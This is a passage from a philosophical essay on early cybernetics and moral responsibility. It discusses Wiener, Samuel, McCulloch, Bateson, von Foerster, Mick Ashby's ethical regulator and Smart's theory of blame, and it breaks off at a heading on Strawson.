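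Wiener thinks criminal law is in a worse state because it has four aims that need four different methods: to frighten other possible offenders, to let the guilty atone, to remove dangerous people from society, and to reform them. Suppose a nurse has carelessly given a fatal overdose and is so shaken that it will never happen again. Removing or reforming her would serve no purpose, but a harsh sentence might still frighten other nurses. Wiener wants the community to decide which aim it wants, because a code that mixes all four will achieve none. In control terms, the law has no settled goal against which its errors can be measured. Wiener doesn't ask the separate question of whether the nurse deserves any punishment. Atonement is the only aim that comes near that question, and he describes atonement as a ritual.

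Wiener's standards of justice are liberty, equality and good will among people. He explains equality as meaning that what is just between A and B stays just if they change places. Bynum argues in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* that these principles follow from a view of human beings as creatures that flourish by learning and processing information. Wiener's own text is less systematic than this suggests. He writes that he can only state what he and those around him think justice needs, and he doubts that anything higher than our moral code could justify it. Like McCulloch, he did not think cybernetics could show what is good.

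### Handing responsibility to a machine

The 1954 edition also contains Wiener's best-known warning about responsibility, which he builds on two stories. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for money on a magic paw and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a bottle and releases a genie that intends to kill him. Wiener compares the paw to a decision-making machine that cannot learn, because both carry out instructions literally. He compares the genie to a machine that learns, which is not obliged to make decisions that we would have made or would accept. Wiener warns that a man who throws his responsibility on either kind of machine will find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind".

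Wiener advises against letting a machine decide our conduct until we have examined the principles on which it works. On this view, the failure occurs when someone hands over the decision without that examination, before the machine acts. An operator who cannot stop a fast machine in time may have an excuse for not stopping it, but still be to blame for switching it on without finding out what it would do. The hospital manager who left the recall letter unopened is in much the same position.

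Wiener then extends the warning to organisations such as bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations. When people serve in one as "cogs and levers and rods", he says, it hardly matters that they are flesh and blood, because anything used as an element in a machine is an element in it. This is a functional claim. It implies that a nurse whose only task is to press "confirm" three hundred times a shift is a component of the dosing system.

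Wiener complains that organisations that use people as components, as the nurse is used, fail to use them "in their full right as responsible human beings". This implies that these people are still responsible and that the organisation wrongs them by ignoring it. He doesn't say how to divide the responsibility for what the whole organisation does, which a later section discusses.

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener describes a type of engineer or manager he calls the gadget worshiper, who admires machines for their speed and accuracy and likes subordinates who never talk back. Wiener suspects that the gadget worshiper also wants to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous decision by placing that responsibility on chance, on superiors whose orders he may not question, or on a device he doesn't fully understand but believes to be objective. Wiener admits that this motive is hard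 to prove in any single case.

Wiener's examples are shipwrecked sailors who draw lots to decide whom to eat first, the defence of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, and the firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks. Each man in the squad can tell himself that he may not have killed anyone. But if one rifle in eight holds a blank, there is only a one-in-eight chance that it was his, and he agreed to fire without knowing. The blank leaves him unsure of the result but doesn't change what he decided to do. The sailors are a less convincing example, because drawing lots may be the fairest way to make a terrible choice, and they may still regard the choice as their own.

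Wiener also proposed keeping people inside the feedback loop. We usually get what we want by comparing intermediate results with what we expected and turning back if they look wrong. We lose this protection if designers put the whole loop inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Fail-safe devices replace only part of it. Engineers can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks down, but only because they have already recognised explosion as a danger. For machine translation, Wiener recommended having an expert translator criticise and correct the machine's work. His proposal describes what people need to stay in control, but comparing results with a target is not enough to make something responsible, since a thermostat does that too and nobody holds it responsible.

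### Refusing to help with weapons

Wiener had done wartime research for anti-aircraft guns, but in January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* published a letter in which he refused to share his work with people who might use it for weapons. Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Call for Ethical Engagement* quotes him explaining that, since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, providing scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He argued that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. Since he did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people, he had to take responsibility for whom he told.

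On Wiener's argument, people are responsible for what others will foreseeably do with their help, as well as for what they do themselves. The argument applies only when the military use is nearly certain and the scientist knows this when he hands the information over. This answers the objection that no scientist could publish anything, since almost any result may have a military use one day. A stronger objection is that the weapon might have been built without him. That would weaken the claim that his refusal prevented anything, but Wiener wrote that he did not want to participate, and a person can participate in something that would have happened anyway.

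Wiener extended this duty beyond weapons. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints a passage from *Cybernetics* where he says that the founders of the new science stand in a moral position that is "not very comfortable". In 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, head of the car workers' union, to warn that automation could cause mass unemployment. Bynum quotes his view that automatic factories would greatly increase the responsibility of planners, because planners could now do things they would not have thought of before. On this view, people become responsible for more as new machines extend what they can do.

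### The argument with Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. His main evidence was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. Samuel had shown that after eight or ten hours of play, a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features that might matter in a position, without saying how much each one mattered.

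A made-up example shows how such a program can depart from its programmer's judgement. Suppose it scores each move by adding 4 points for every piece gained and subtracting 1 for every square of mobility lost. A move that wins a piece but loses three squares of mobility scores 4 − 3 = 1, so the program chooses it over a quiet move that scores 0. The program then raises the penalty to 2 per square because that better fits its record of won and lost games. The same capture now scores 4 − 6 = −2, so the program makes the quiet move instead. The programmer wrote the procedure for changing the penalty, but did not choose the number 2 and may never have thought about this position.

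Wiener concluded that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations, and that this makes them dangerous as well as useful. We may be able to understand any machine eventually, but it may finish its task long before we do. Being able to switch it off is not enough if we don't know when to do so. Wiener compares us to patients with *tabes dorsalis*, who have healthy muscles but cannot stand because they lack feedback from their limbs. He also describes a bottle factory set to maximum production, whose owner may go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He therefore says we had better be sure that the purpose we put into the machine is the one we really desire.

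Wiener compares the problem of controlling intelligent machines to slavery. He says slavery is not only cruel but also self-contradictory, because the owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, and complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". Slaves were moral agents whom their owners wronged, but Wiener uses the comparison only to make a point about control. He doesn't ask whether an intelligent machine could be wronged or could be to blame.

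Samuel published a refutation in *Science* in September of the same year. In the passages that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces, he says that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". He argues that, apart from the occasional malfunction, a machine puts out only what someone has put in. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. According to Samuel, anyone who thinks otherwise believes either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

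Samuel and Wiener agreed about what the checkers program did, and much of their disagreement comes from the phrase "put in". Samuel was right that the new penalty came from a procedure he had supplied. But it doesn't follow that he foresaw the penalty or the moves it led to, and Wiener's argument depends only on that lack of foresight. The distinction also matters for blame, because a programmer can be the source of everything a machine does and still not know enough to be blameworthy for a particular move. Samuel's final choice between magic and illusion leaves out the functionalist position that people have a will and that it is a mechanism of a certain kind.

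Samuel never changed his mind. In draft comments for a mathematician who had asked him to review one of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession" and accused his followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". That second charge does not apply to Wiener himself, who had written in 1954 that the danger came from what people make of machines. Samuel quoted and agreed with an earlier statement by Wiener that machines threaten us only as an embodiment of our own stupidities. Both men held that people would be at fault, though Samuel thought the fears had turned out to be largely unjustified.

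### When a machine learns to cheat

Suppose that one of McCulloch's ethical machines learns a form of cheating from its opponent and then uses it against someone who plays fair. McCulloch can explain in detail how this happened, but his theory has no place for the question of who is to blame. Wiener considered a similar machine in 1954 and said that a badly chosen set of opponents might ruin it, as bad riders ruin a horse. He would want whoever chose the opponents to answer for the result. He also saw a hazard in what McCulloch called freedom, and would presumably have felt safer with the virtuous machine. He wrote that a learning machine may turn without notice into one that does something else entirely, unless its designers build in the rules of chess as constraints.

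McCulloch thus modelled norms but left out responsibility. Wiener insisted that responsibility belongs to people, but he never modelled it or said what makes people answerable. The differences he mentions between people and machines, such as the brain's ability to work with vague ideas, are mostly differences in ability, and in 1960 he wrote that he could foresee no particular limit to the logical level at which machines might operate. If machines came to match people's abilities, he would need another reason to assign all responsibility to people.

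At the end of his paper on robots, McCulloch suggests that we can see man as a Turing machine with only two fixed feedbacks, a desire to play and a desire to win. But people also accuse one another, make excuses and apologise. McCulloch does not say whether those two desires are enough to produce this behaviour in a machine that learns, or whether his description of man is incomplete.

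## Why did early cyberneticists develop no theory of moral agency?

By the mid-1950s the cyberneticists had a theory of purpose, a machine that searched for its own stable settings, and a design for robots that learn the rules of a game. They were also willing to apply one theory to both people and machines. Ashby wrote that "the materiality is irrelevant" (quoted in Encyclopedia.com's *Cybernetics*). Yet none of them went on to explain what makes something an appropriate target of praise or blame.

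The early cyberneticists may have developed no theory of moral agency because they described behaviour from the outside, or because they thought science could not establish what is good. They set themselves both limits but gave neither as a reason for avoiding moral agency, so even these two explanations are inferences. Most of the case for three other explanations comes from critics and historians. The cyberneticists may have wanted to explain the mind without a subject, meaning someone who has experiences, makes decisions and can say "I did it". Wiener may have reserved responsibility for human beings and so left it out of his science. Or the cyberneticists may have been working too early to develop such a theory.

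### Describing behaviour from outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues' 1943 method leaves out an object's inner organisation, which makes it hard to say what someone meant to do. Suppose two nurses each set a pump to 100 when the right rate is 10, one by mistake and the other to kill the patient. Over those few seconds, the input and output are the same for both. A longer record might distinguish them, since the nurse who slipped would rush to correct the rate after noticing the mistake, but we would then be using behaviour as evidence of an intention, which the method does not include.

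The 1943 paper also reports that no qualitative difference between organisms and machines had yet appeared. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (1999), in *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled*, objects that the paper adopts a point of view that hides the most obvious differences, those of internal structure.

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, raises a related objection about who owns a goal, drawn from the continental European philosophers who criticised cybernetics in the mid-twentieth century. A knife has an extrinsic purpose, given by its maker or user, whereas an organism has an intrinsic one because its own activity is directed toward its growth and survival. Nahas argues that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it, and that the cybernetic account leaves such an agent undefined. If that is right, the account lacked something any theory of moral agency needs,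 since nobody can be responsible for pursuing a goal that belongs to no one.

The cyberneticists did not keep strictly to their method of comparing inputs with outputs, because their appeal to voluntary acts relies on our own awareness of those acts. Rosenblueth and colleagues also point out that an experimenter who stimulates the motor areas of the brain does not reproduce a voluntary act, because the stimulation sets off the output pathways without setting off a purpose. Every theory of responsibility has to draw a similar distinction. If an electrode makes a patient's arm strike a nurse, the patient has not hit anybody in the sense that matters for blame. Rosenblueth and colleagues thus had the beginning of an account of action in their 1943 paper, but they used it only to defend the word "purpose".

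Rosenblueth and Wiener again departed from their behavioral method when they answered Taylor. He had described a submarine that follows a boat because a cable ties it to the boat. From outside, it tracks its target as faithfully as a homing torpedo does. They correctly replied that the cable is not a feedback mechanism, but as Hayles notes, they had to discuss what was inside the system to say so. McCulloch and Ashby went further and described the inner workings of their machines in detail.

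Another, more general reason to doubt that the method was decisive is that Floridi and Sanders later built a theory of moral agency from observable features alone. Many philosophers reject that theory, but it shows that someone who looks only at behaviour can at least attempt one.

### Facts and values

McCulloch thought that "science has nothing to say" about good and evil, but he left open whether somebody might work out a theory of the good as people work out mathematics.

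Ashby reached a similar position from the study of organisation. In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) wrote that "there is no such thing as 'good organization' in any absolute sense", because an organisation that is good in one context, or by one criterion, may be bad by another. Requiring a second nurse to confirm every pump setting is a good way to organise a hospital ward by the criterion of catching slips, but a bad one when a patient's heart has stopped and no second nurse is nearby. We cannot tell from the arrangement itself which criterion to use.

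Of all the explanations, this one has the best support in the cyberneticists' own words. It explains well why they never tried to derive right and wrong from feedback. It does much less to explain why they had no theory of responsibility, because many questions about responsibility are factual. A scientist can investigate whether the nurse knew what rate the pump was running at, whether she could have stopped it, and whether she would have acted differently if someone had given her a reason to, without deciding whether overdoses are bad.

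The same goes for blame as a practice. An anthropologist can record whom the members of a group blame and which excuses they accept, without joining in. McCulloch had already treated the rules of games this way, so his view of science allowed him to treat accusations and excuses the same way. Ashby's relativism is also compatible with this approach. Pressing "confirm" without reading the number is a fault relative to the ward's rules, and we can ask what a nurse, or a machine, must be like to be capable of committing it.

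The early cyberneticists did care about ethics. Ramage and Bissell's *Cyberneticists at war and peace* describes several who struggled with ethical questions, sometimes with serious consequences for themselves. Wiener turned down all military funding after the war, and the FBI investigated him in the early 1950s. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist from Vienna who ran the main American laboratory for cybernetics, did no military research. After a 1970 law restricted the Defense Department to funding specifically military work, he refused to relabel his research as military, and the laboratory closed in 1976.

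These stands rule out indifference as an explanation. But they concern what scientists ought to do, and a person can act conscientiously without a theory of what makes people responsible.

### A mind without a subject

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy offers a bolder explanation in *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, published by Metanexus. He argues that cybernetics was a decisive step toward the view that the conscious, willing person is not the source of thought and action. He imagines a lady asking a cybernetician whether a machine could think, and the cybernetician replying that she is a machine herself, yet very proud of thinking. In Dupuy's view, cybernetics aimed to mechanise the mind, not to make machines more human.

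Dupuy's best evidence comes from the Macy conferences, the meetings in New York where the group worked out its ideas. One member, the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie, defended Freud's theory of the unconscious, and his colleagues often made fun of him for it. Freud explained a person's puzzling behaviour by a hidden part of the mind with its own desires and beliefs, which amounts to putting a second person inside the first. Dupuy says the cyberneticists objected to this second person, not to any insult to human dignity, because they wanted an explanation with no person in it at any level.

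If that was the aim, a theory of moral agency was unlikely to follow, because a complete explanation would leave nobody to blame. Dupuy finds this alarming because people who think of the mind as a machine can hope to redesign it, which gives them more responsibility. He thinks the same view prevents them from meeting that responsibility, since it treats will and conscience as mere appearance.

The first of two problems with this account of the cyberneticists' aims is that explaining something differs from explaining it away. A physiologist who shows how the heart pumps blood doesn't show that there are no hearts. Rosenblueth and his colleagues wanted to make purpose scientifically respectable again, and McCulloch spoke readily of machines that want to play and are free. They seem to have thought that wanting and freedom were real and had mechanisms. Dupuy is rather quick to answer the further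 question of whether a mechanism can also explain responsibility.

The other problem is that Dupuy relies partly on how other people used cybernetics. In the 1950s and 1960s, French thinkers such as the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan used it to attack the idea of the autonomous subject. Lacan replaced Freud's death wish, in which a person somehow desires suffering, with the senseless repetition of an automaton. This shows that cybernetics could be used to attack the autonomous subject, but not that Wiener or Ashby had that aim.

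In the Metanexus essay, Dupuy says that cybernetics was both an attack on the subject and the height of humanism. The second description comes from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who saw in cybernetics the promise of man's complete mastery of the world. A scientist who treats the mind as an artefact lowers it to the rank of a thing, but also raises the scientist's own mind to the position of that thing's designer. Somebody then has to decide what the designer ought to do, and the theory includes no account of whoever makes that decision.

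### Wiener's exception for human beings

Hayles finds the same tension in Wiener himself. She describes him as devoted to the "liberal humanist subject", a coherent, rational self with a right to autonomy and a sense of its own agency. For example, he opposed lobotomy when Kubie and many others endorsed it. But his science kept weakening the boundary around this self. Wiener wrote that "we are not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves". He also suggested that emotions may be control mechanisms that govern learning, in which case a machine might have them too.

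In *Cybernetics*, Wiener compares the scents that animals use to attract mates with the hormones inside a body. According to Hayles, the comparison suggests that a person is something like a membrane through which messages flow, with no clear place for an independent will. Wiener calls the idea interesting but declines to give an opinion on it. Hayles thinks he dropped it because it disturbed him, but the passage is equally consistent with a mathematician declining to rule on a question in biology because he didn't know the answer. Her broader case is stronger, since Wiener repeatedly insisted on human responsibility but never tried to derive it from his theory.

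This chapter on Wiener is part of *How We Became Posthuman* (Hayles, 1999), a longer history of how cybernetic writing took apart the liberal humanist subject. Dupuy admired the book. He remarks that he and Hayles had worked from the same records of the Macy conferences for years without hearing of each other, and had reached compatible but often divergent readings.

Dupuy and Hayles disagree most about Wiener. Dupuy casts him as the champion of control and mastery, and thinks that anyone who takes him as typical will get only a superficial idea of cybernetics. Hayles treats him as a central figure who was frightened by where his own ideas led. So on Dupuy's reading the theory has no moral agent because the project was succeeding, while on Hayles's reading it has none because its founder drew back from its implications. They can both be right if Dupuy's account applies to the group as a whole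 and Hayles's to Wiener. On Wiener himself Hayles is more convincing, because someone who mainly wanted mastery would hardly have written so many pages warning managers and generals against it.

Hans Jonas had already turned this tension into a philosophical objection in a 1953 essay. He argued that the cybernetician explains everybody's behaviour except his own. If asked why he studies cybernetics, the cybernetician will say that he wants to know the truth or hopes to do some good, and won't mention feedback loops. He therefore credits himself with a kind of purpose that no one has under his theory. No equation in *Cybernetics*, for example, describes a reason like the one Wiener gave for refusing to help with weapons.

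A cybernetician could reply that explaining a thought by a mechanism doesn't rule out explaining it by reasons. When a calculator shows 12 for 7 + 5, the current in its circuits explains the display, and 12 is also the right answer. Similarly, a feedback mechanism in the brain might enable a scientist to care about the truth. This reply seems to me fair in principle, but the cybernetician must still explain how a mechanism can respond to a reason as a reason, and in the early theory mechanisms responded only to errors.

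Jonas's charge also fits some cyberneticists better than others. McCulloch compares his ethical machine, which can never be certain of the rules, to "us poor scientists", so he thought the theory applied to himself. But in the same paper he writes of "we, their creators", who decide what to build into the machines and what to leave out, and he drew no circuit for that decision.

### Were they too early?

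Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, places the beginnings of early cybernetics in the early 1940s and its decline about a decade later. Much of the philosophy that would have helped cyberneticists develop a theory of moral agency came afterwards. Hilary Putnam began to set out functionalism about the mind in 1960. Strawson published his essay on the reactive attitudes in 1962. Harry Frankfurt's account of free will, on which a person can want to have different desires, appeared in 1971, and Fischer and Ravizza's book on guidance control appeared in 1998.

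The machines were also simple. In 1943 Rosenblueth and colleagues expected any robot an engineer could then build to have "quite rudimentary" learning and memory. Nobody would have blamed such a robot for anything, so there was no urgent practical need to work out what would make it blameworthy.

Malapi-Nelson attributes the collapse of cybernetics to problems in its own theory, whereas historians usually explain it by outside causes such as lack of funding. Ashby had extended the idea of a machine to learning and adaptation, but these turned out to be hard to mechanise, and John von Neumann had found serious limits in the mechanical model of the brain. A moral agent must be able to learn and adapt, so a cybernetic theory of moral agency would have depended on parts of the science that did not yet work.

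Timing cannot be the whole explanation, though. In his 1930 account of responsibility, Schlick asked where a motive must act, which is very nearly the question of where to apply a correction. A cyberneticist who wanted a theory of blame could have started there. McCulloch lacked suitable machines, but he still imagined a hundred robots with enormous memories and asked how they would learn to behave. He could also have asked how they would learn to apologise.

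### Bateson and the blind man's cane

If the founders lacked a theory of moral agency only because they came too early, we would expect their successors to have developed one. Gregory Bateson, an anthropologist who attended the Macy conferences, applied cybernetics to families, mental illness and the natural world. Hayles reports that he puzzled his graduate students by asking whether a blind man's cane is part of the man. Most of them thought that a person ends at the skin. But the man steers by what he feels of the pavement through the cane, so explaining how he walks requires following the information from the street through the cane and the hand to the brain, and back through the legs.

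Bateson generalized from such cases in a 1971 essay on alcoholism. He describes a man felling a tree with an axe. Each stroke depends on the shape of the cut left by the last one, so the process that corrects the strokes runs through the tree, eyes, brain, muscles and axe. Bateson held that the mental process belongs to this whole loop. The man will say "I cut down the tree", as though a separate self had acted on a separate object. Bateson thought this a mistake, and added that no part of such a system can have one-sided control over the rest.

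In the overdose case, the nurse responds to the screen, the screen to the software, the software to the keystrokes, and the nurse again to an alert's failure to sound. If the mind is the whole loop, then the loop gave the overdose and no single part did. That leaves no one to blame, unless we are prepared to blame a loop. Hayles gives a more troubling case. After the cane, she lists other devices that join a person in one system, ending with a fighter pilot's helmet that fires weapons when he speaks. Few people would accept that the helmet shares in the decision to kill.

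The weak step in this argument is the one from control to blame. Bateson may well be right that no part of a loop controls the rest on its own, but responsibility does not require that kind of control. A driver doesn't control the road or the weather, but is still to blame for speeding on ice. Blame depends on whether the driver had enough control to slow down and enough knowledge to see why it was necessary, and Bateson's account of the loop does not specify how much of either is enough.

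Bateson did not apply the conclusion himself either. In a 1966 lecture he condemned the Treaty of Versailles as one of the great sellouts of history, because Germany had surrendered on the terms of President Wilson's Fourteen Points and then received harsher ones. He then traced the damage through the following decades as a systems theorist would, but he had begun by accusing people of betrayal.

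### Von Foerster and the observer

Von Foerster, by contrast, put the responsible person at the centre. He started by distinguishing two kinds of machine. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. A non-trivial machine has internal states that change as it runs, so its response to an input depends on its history.

A box has two buttons, A and B, and a light. In its first state, A gives green and B gives red. In its second state, the colours are reversed. Every press of B switches the state after the light shows. If the box starts in its first state, someone who presses A, A, B, A will see green, green, red, red. The first two presses make it look certain that A gives green, but the last press of A gives red.

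With four buttons and four colours, there are only 4⁴ = 256 different trivial machines. If the machine also has four internal states, there are 16 combinations of state and button, and each can lead to any of 16 combinations of colour and next state, which makes 16¹⁶ possible designs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. An observer who could rule out a million designs every second would need more than half a million years to go through them all.

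Von Foerster thought that people are non-trivial and that institutions try to make them trivial. A school, for example, rewards the pupil who gives the expected answer every time. If he is right, nobody can excuse an act just by citing what provoked it, since the same provocation might have led to something else. But being hard to predict doesn't make something responsible. The box with two buttons and Ashby's homeostat are both non-trivial, and both are deterministic.

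He also changed the field's subject. Early cybernetics, he said, dealt with observed systems, while "second-order" cybernetics deals with observing systems, including cyberneticians themselves. In the Encyclopedia.com article, the cybernetician Ranulph Glanville dates this change to the early 1970s. This change answers part of Jonas's complaint, because scientists now have to include themselves in the description.

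Von Foerster connected the observer to responsibility through what he called undecidable questions. Whether 4,718 is divisible by 7 is decidable, since anyone who accepts the rules of arithmetic must accept the answer. The question of whether reality exists independently of our knowing it is undecidable, because no accepted procedure could settle it. He concluded that "only we can decide the undecidable". Since we cannot point to rules that fix the answer to such a question, the answer is our own choice and we are responsible for it.

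This view is partly right. People do use procedures to avoid responsibility, and von Foerster complained, much as Wiener had, about institutions in which everyone can claim to have had no choice. But as a theory of responsibility, it leaves out most of what people are responsible for. Whether the screen shows 10 or 100 is a decidable question, and we can still blame a nurse who does not bother to look. The theory also does not explain who is capable of deciding in the relevant sense, since a tossed coin can settle an undecidable question and nobody holds the coin responsible.

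Glanville tries to fill this second gap with autonomy. An autonomous system builds and maintains itself, and he infers that it is therefore responsible for what it does. But the model for such systems is the living cell. If maintaining itself were enough to make a system morally responsible, a bacterium would be morally responsible for the infection it causes, and most of us would say it is responsible only in the causal sense. The word "autonomous" seems to mean one thing in biology and another in ethics, and the inference treats them as the same.

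Glanville also treats blame as a pattern that observers construct, and mentions psychotherapies that help people see it that way. This may be good advice for someone trapped in resentment over a quarrel, but it is poor advice for a patient whose nurse ignored the screen, because the patient's complaint is about what the nurse did and may be true.

Von Foerster did offer a principle for action: "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." The rule is attractive for teachers and therapists but works badly in a hospital. A hospital would want a pump that blocks any rate above a safe limit precisely because it gives the nurse fewer choices.

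### How far the explanations go

Von Foerster's career suggests that the outside view, the separation of facts from values, and bad timing were not the main obstacle, though one case proves little. He put the observer back into the science, did not think that scientists must keep quiet about values, and wrote about ethics into the 1990s, late enough to have read the philosophers whom the founders missed. He still produced no account of what makes something a moral agent.

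Like Wiener, he started by assuming that people are responsible and asked what they should do about it. Bateson started from the whole loop and never arrived at a person who could be to blame, which makes him the best example of the tendency Dupuy describes. Jonas's objection therefore seems the most fundamental, if we read it as being about what the theory left unexplained. The cyberneticists had a science of mechanisms and a strong sense of their own responsibilities, but they did not try to use that science to explain their sense of responsibility.

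The other explanations still account for particular cases. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) distinguishes an act from a movement, but its method leaves no place for intentions. McCulloch's and Ashby's views on value explain why they offered no theory of right and wrong. The simplicity of the machines and the lack of relevant philosophy explain why nobody much missed a theory of moral agency. Hayles's account of Wiener's anxiety is plausible, but it concerns only his motives. Ashby and McCulloch show little sign of that anxiety, and they did not produce a theory of responsibility either.

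## Can conscience and blame be explained as feedback?

Some later writers described morality itself as a control system, which the founders of cybernetics had not done. Ray Spier, a chartered engineer and chartered biologist, published a four-page editorial called *Ethics as a control system component* (1996) in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, a journal he co-edited. The title implies that ethics has a function in a larger system, as a thermostat does in a heating system.

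A feedback loop needs a standard, a comparison and a correction. On a hospital ward, the standard might be the rule that a nurse reads the rate on an infusion pump before pressing "confirm". A colleague who sees her press it without looking compares her action with the rule and reprimands her. If that works, she reads the rate next time and the colleague has no further reason to reprimand her. A 2001 model describes morality as a literal feedback loop, in which moral rules are the reference values, and disapproval, blame and punishment are the negative feedback that people give one another for breaking them.

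Treating blame as feedback explains why people usually reproach one another more for a large lapse than for a small one, and why they stop when the conduct improves. Blame can also overcorrect, like a helmsman who turns too hard. A nurse whose colleagues humiliate her over one missed check may start checking everything three times, so that her patients get their drugs late.

### A second loop inside the person

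Social feedback sometimes pushes people toward the wrong decision. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, resisted intense pressure to approve thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. If only other people's disapproval had guided her, she would have given in. The 2001 model therefore adds a second loop inside the person and makes moral autonomy depend on it. Someone with a conscience compares her own conduct with the rule and corrects it, whether or not anyone else objects.

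A made-up case shows how the two loops might combine. Colleagues on a rushed ward think it is enough to check 40 per cent of doses, and they tease anyone slower. One nurse's own standard is 100 per cent. Suppose each loop pulls her toward its standard with a force proportional to the distance that remains. If *a* is the strength of the social pull and *b* the strength of her conscience, she settles at the percentage *x* where the two pulls cancel:

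*a*(*x* − 40) = *b*(100 − *x*), so *x* = (40*a* + 100*b*) / (*a* + *b*)

With no conscience, she checks 40 per cent of doses. She checks 70 per cent if her conscience and her colleagues' opinion influence her equally, and 88 per cent if her conscience is four times as strong. She reaches 100 per cent only if her colleagues' opinion has no effect on her.

That seems realistic for many wards. Kelsey's decision was a yes or a no, so a stronger inner pull could have settled it outright. But the same equation would also describe an official who blocked a safe vaccine out of superstition and held firm against everyone. We admire Kelsey because she had good grounds to doubt the evidence that the drug was safe, and neither loop has a way to check the grounds for its own standard. Kant used "autonomy" for a will that gives itself its own law, whereas the inner loop enforces a law it already has.

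### Mick Ashby's ethical regulator

A conscience can also stop people before they act. In *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Paradigm* (2022), Mick Ashby designs a regulator to do this, building on the work of W. Ross Ashby, who made the homeostat. Mick Ashby starts from a theorem by Ross Ashby and Roger Conant, and infers from it that any effective regulator needs a model of what it regulates.

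His simplest regulator has a purpose, a model of this kind, an observer that feeds data to the model, an intelligence that chooses actions, and a channel for carrying them out. A reflexive regulator adds a second set of these parts, with a model of the regulator itself. A two-armed robot with a model of itself could notice that one arm had failed and try to finish the job with the other.

An ethical regulator adds a third set of model, observer and intelligence. The model describes acceptable situations, and the observer monitors the action that the rest of the system plans. The intelligence checks the action's likely outcome against the model and vetoes the action if the outcome is unacceptable, so the system has to plan again. Ashby calls this part the system's "conscience".

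In a pump built this way, the first model would predict what a given rate does to the patient, the second might record that the alarm is out of order, and the third would store the hospital's dose limits. When the nurse pressed "confirm" at 100, the pump would not start, which would have saved the patient in the overdose case. But a simple lock on high rates, which nobody thinks has a conscience, would do nearly the same job, so it is hard to see a conscience in the pump.

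Ashby believes that people contain a similar mechanism, which stops most adults just before they make a hurtful remark. Its signal is a gut feeling of warning or encouragement, or no feeling at all. But the outcomes he says trigger encouragement include money and the object of an addiction, and the mechanism also stops acts that would injure the person himself. A fear of heights and a horror of cruelty would therefore work in the same way. He cites an experiment in which brain activity revealed people's decisions up to ten seconds before they were aware of them, and he treats the gap as time for the check. The experiment doesn't show that the brain was checking anything during that gap.

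The third model needs a source for its content. *Ethical Systems & Ethical Cybernetics* lists nine things a regulator needs to be both effective and ethical, including truth about the past and present, and ethics in the form of "unambiguously prioritized rules". *How to Apply the Ethical Regulator Theorem to Crises* gives laws, regulations and strong cultural conventions as examples of such rules. Ashby accepts that his ethical regulator is in effect a strictly law-abiding one.

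This is a sensible specification for pumps and robots, especially since Ashby thinks people can't generally agree on what is ethical. But as an account of conscience, it brings back the problem the inner loop was meant to solve. If a country's laws told hospitals to turn away patients of one race, the regulator would veto their admission, while a nurse with a conscience might let them in.

The regulator's veto is also useless once the act is over, whereas people's consciences often trouble them most about things they can no longer change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* attributes to Aristotle the view that people who do something terrible through innocent ignorance should regret it deeply, but that onlookers should pity or console them rather than blame them. The nurse whose pump doubled a keystroke is in this position. Her colleagues would tell her it wasn't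 her fault, but would think less of her if she agreed and felt no regret.

If guilt were only other people's reproach, internalized and based on the same rule, the nurse and her colleagues should reach the same verdict. A defender of the feedback model can reply that her regret is useful because it moves her to help put things right. That is plausible, but she did not break the rule, so her conscience must also have another standard.

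### Smart's theory of blame

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart reached a similar view of blame without using the vocabulary of control. According to the PhilArchive abstract of "Free will, praise and blame" (1961), he tried to refute the libertarian theory of free will and asked how our attitudes of praise and blame should change as a result. Libertarians hold that we have free will and that determinism would rule it out. Smart was as much a mechanist as any cyberneticist. According to a review of his work in The New York Review of Books, he suggested that a computer could in principle be programmed to carry out even the informal parts of scientific method.

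According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smart holds that blaming someone for an act has two parts. We judge the act negatively, which Smart calls "dispraise", and we hold the person responsible for it. Holding her responsible means only that she would not have done it if she had been given a motive not to. Any penalty should supply such a motive for the future.

Like Schlick's theory, this exempts the pump, because no motive would have made it run at 10. It also explains why we excuse people who were forced, since another motive would have made no difference to someone who was pushed.

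However, Smart's test makes people responsible for too much, because a big enough incentive can prevent almost any slip. A nurse who earned a month's pay for every error she caught would read each number five times, but that doesn't make it a fault to read it once. Whether it is a fault depends on how much care others may reasonably demand of her, which the test doesn't determine.

The theory also makes blame depend on how people respond to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reacts badly to criticism but would behave better if flattered. A utilitarian, who judges practices by their consequences, can reply that we often do flatter such people and blame them behind their backs. But on this account, they deserve criticism only in the sense that a cracked mug does, because it is useful for everyone to know about the flaw.

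### Strawson's objection

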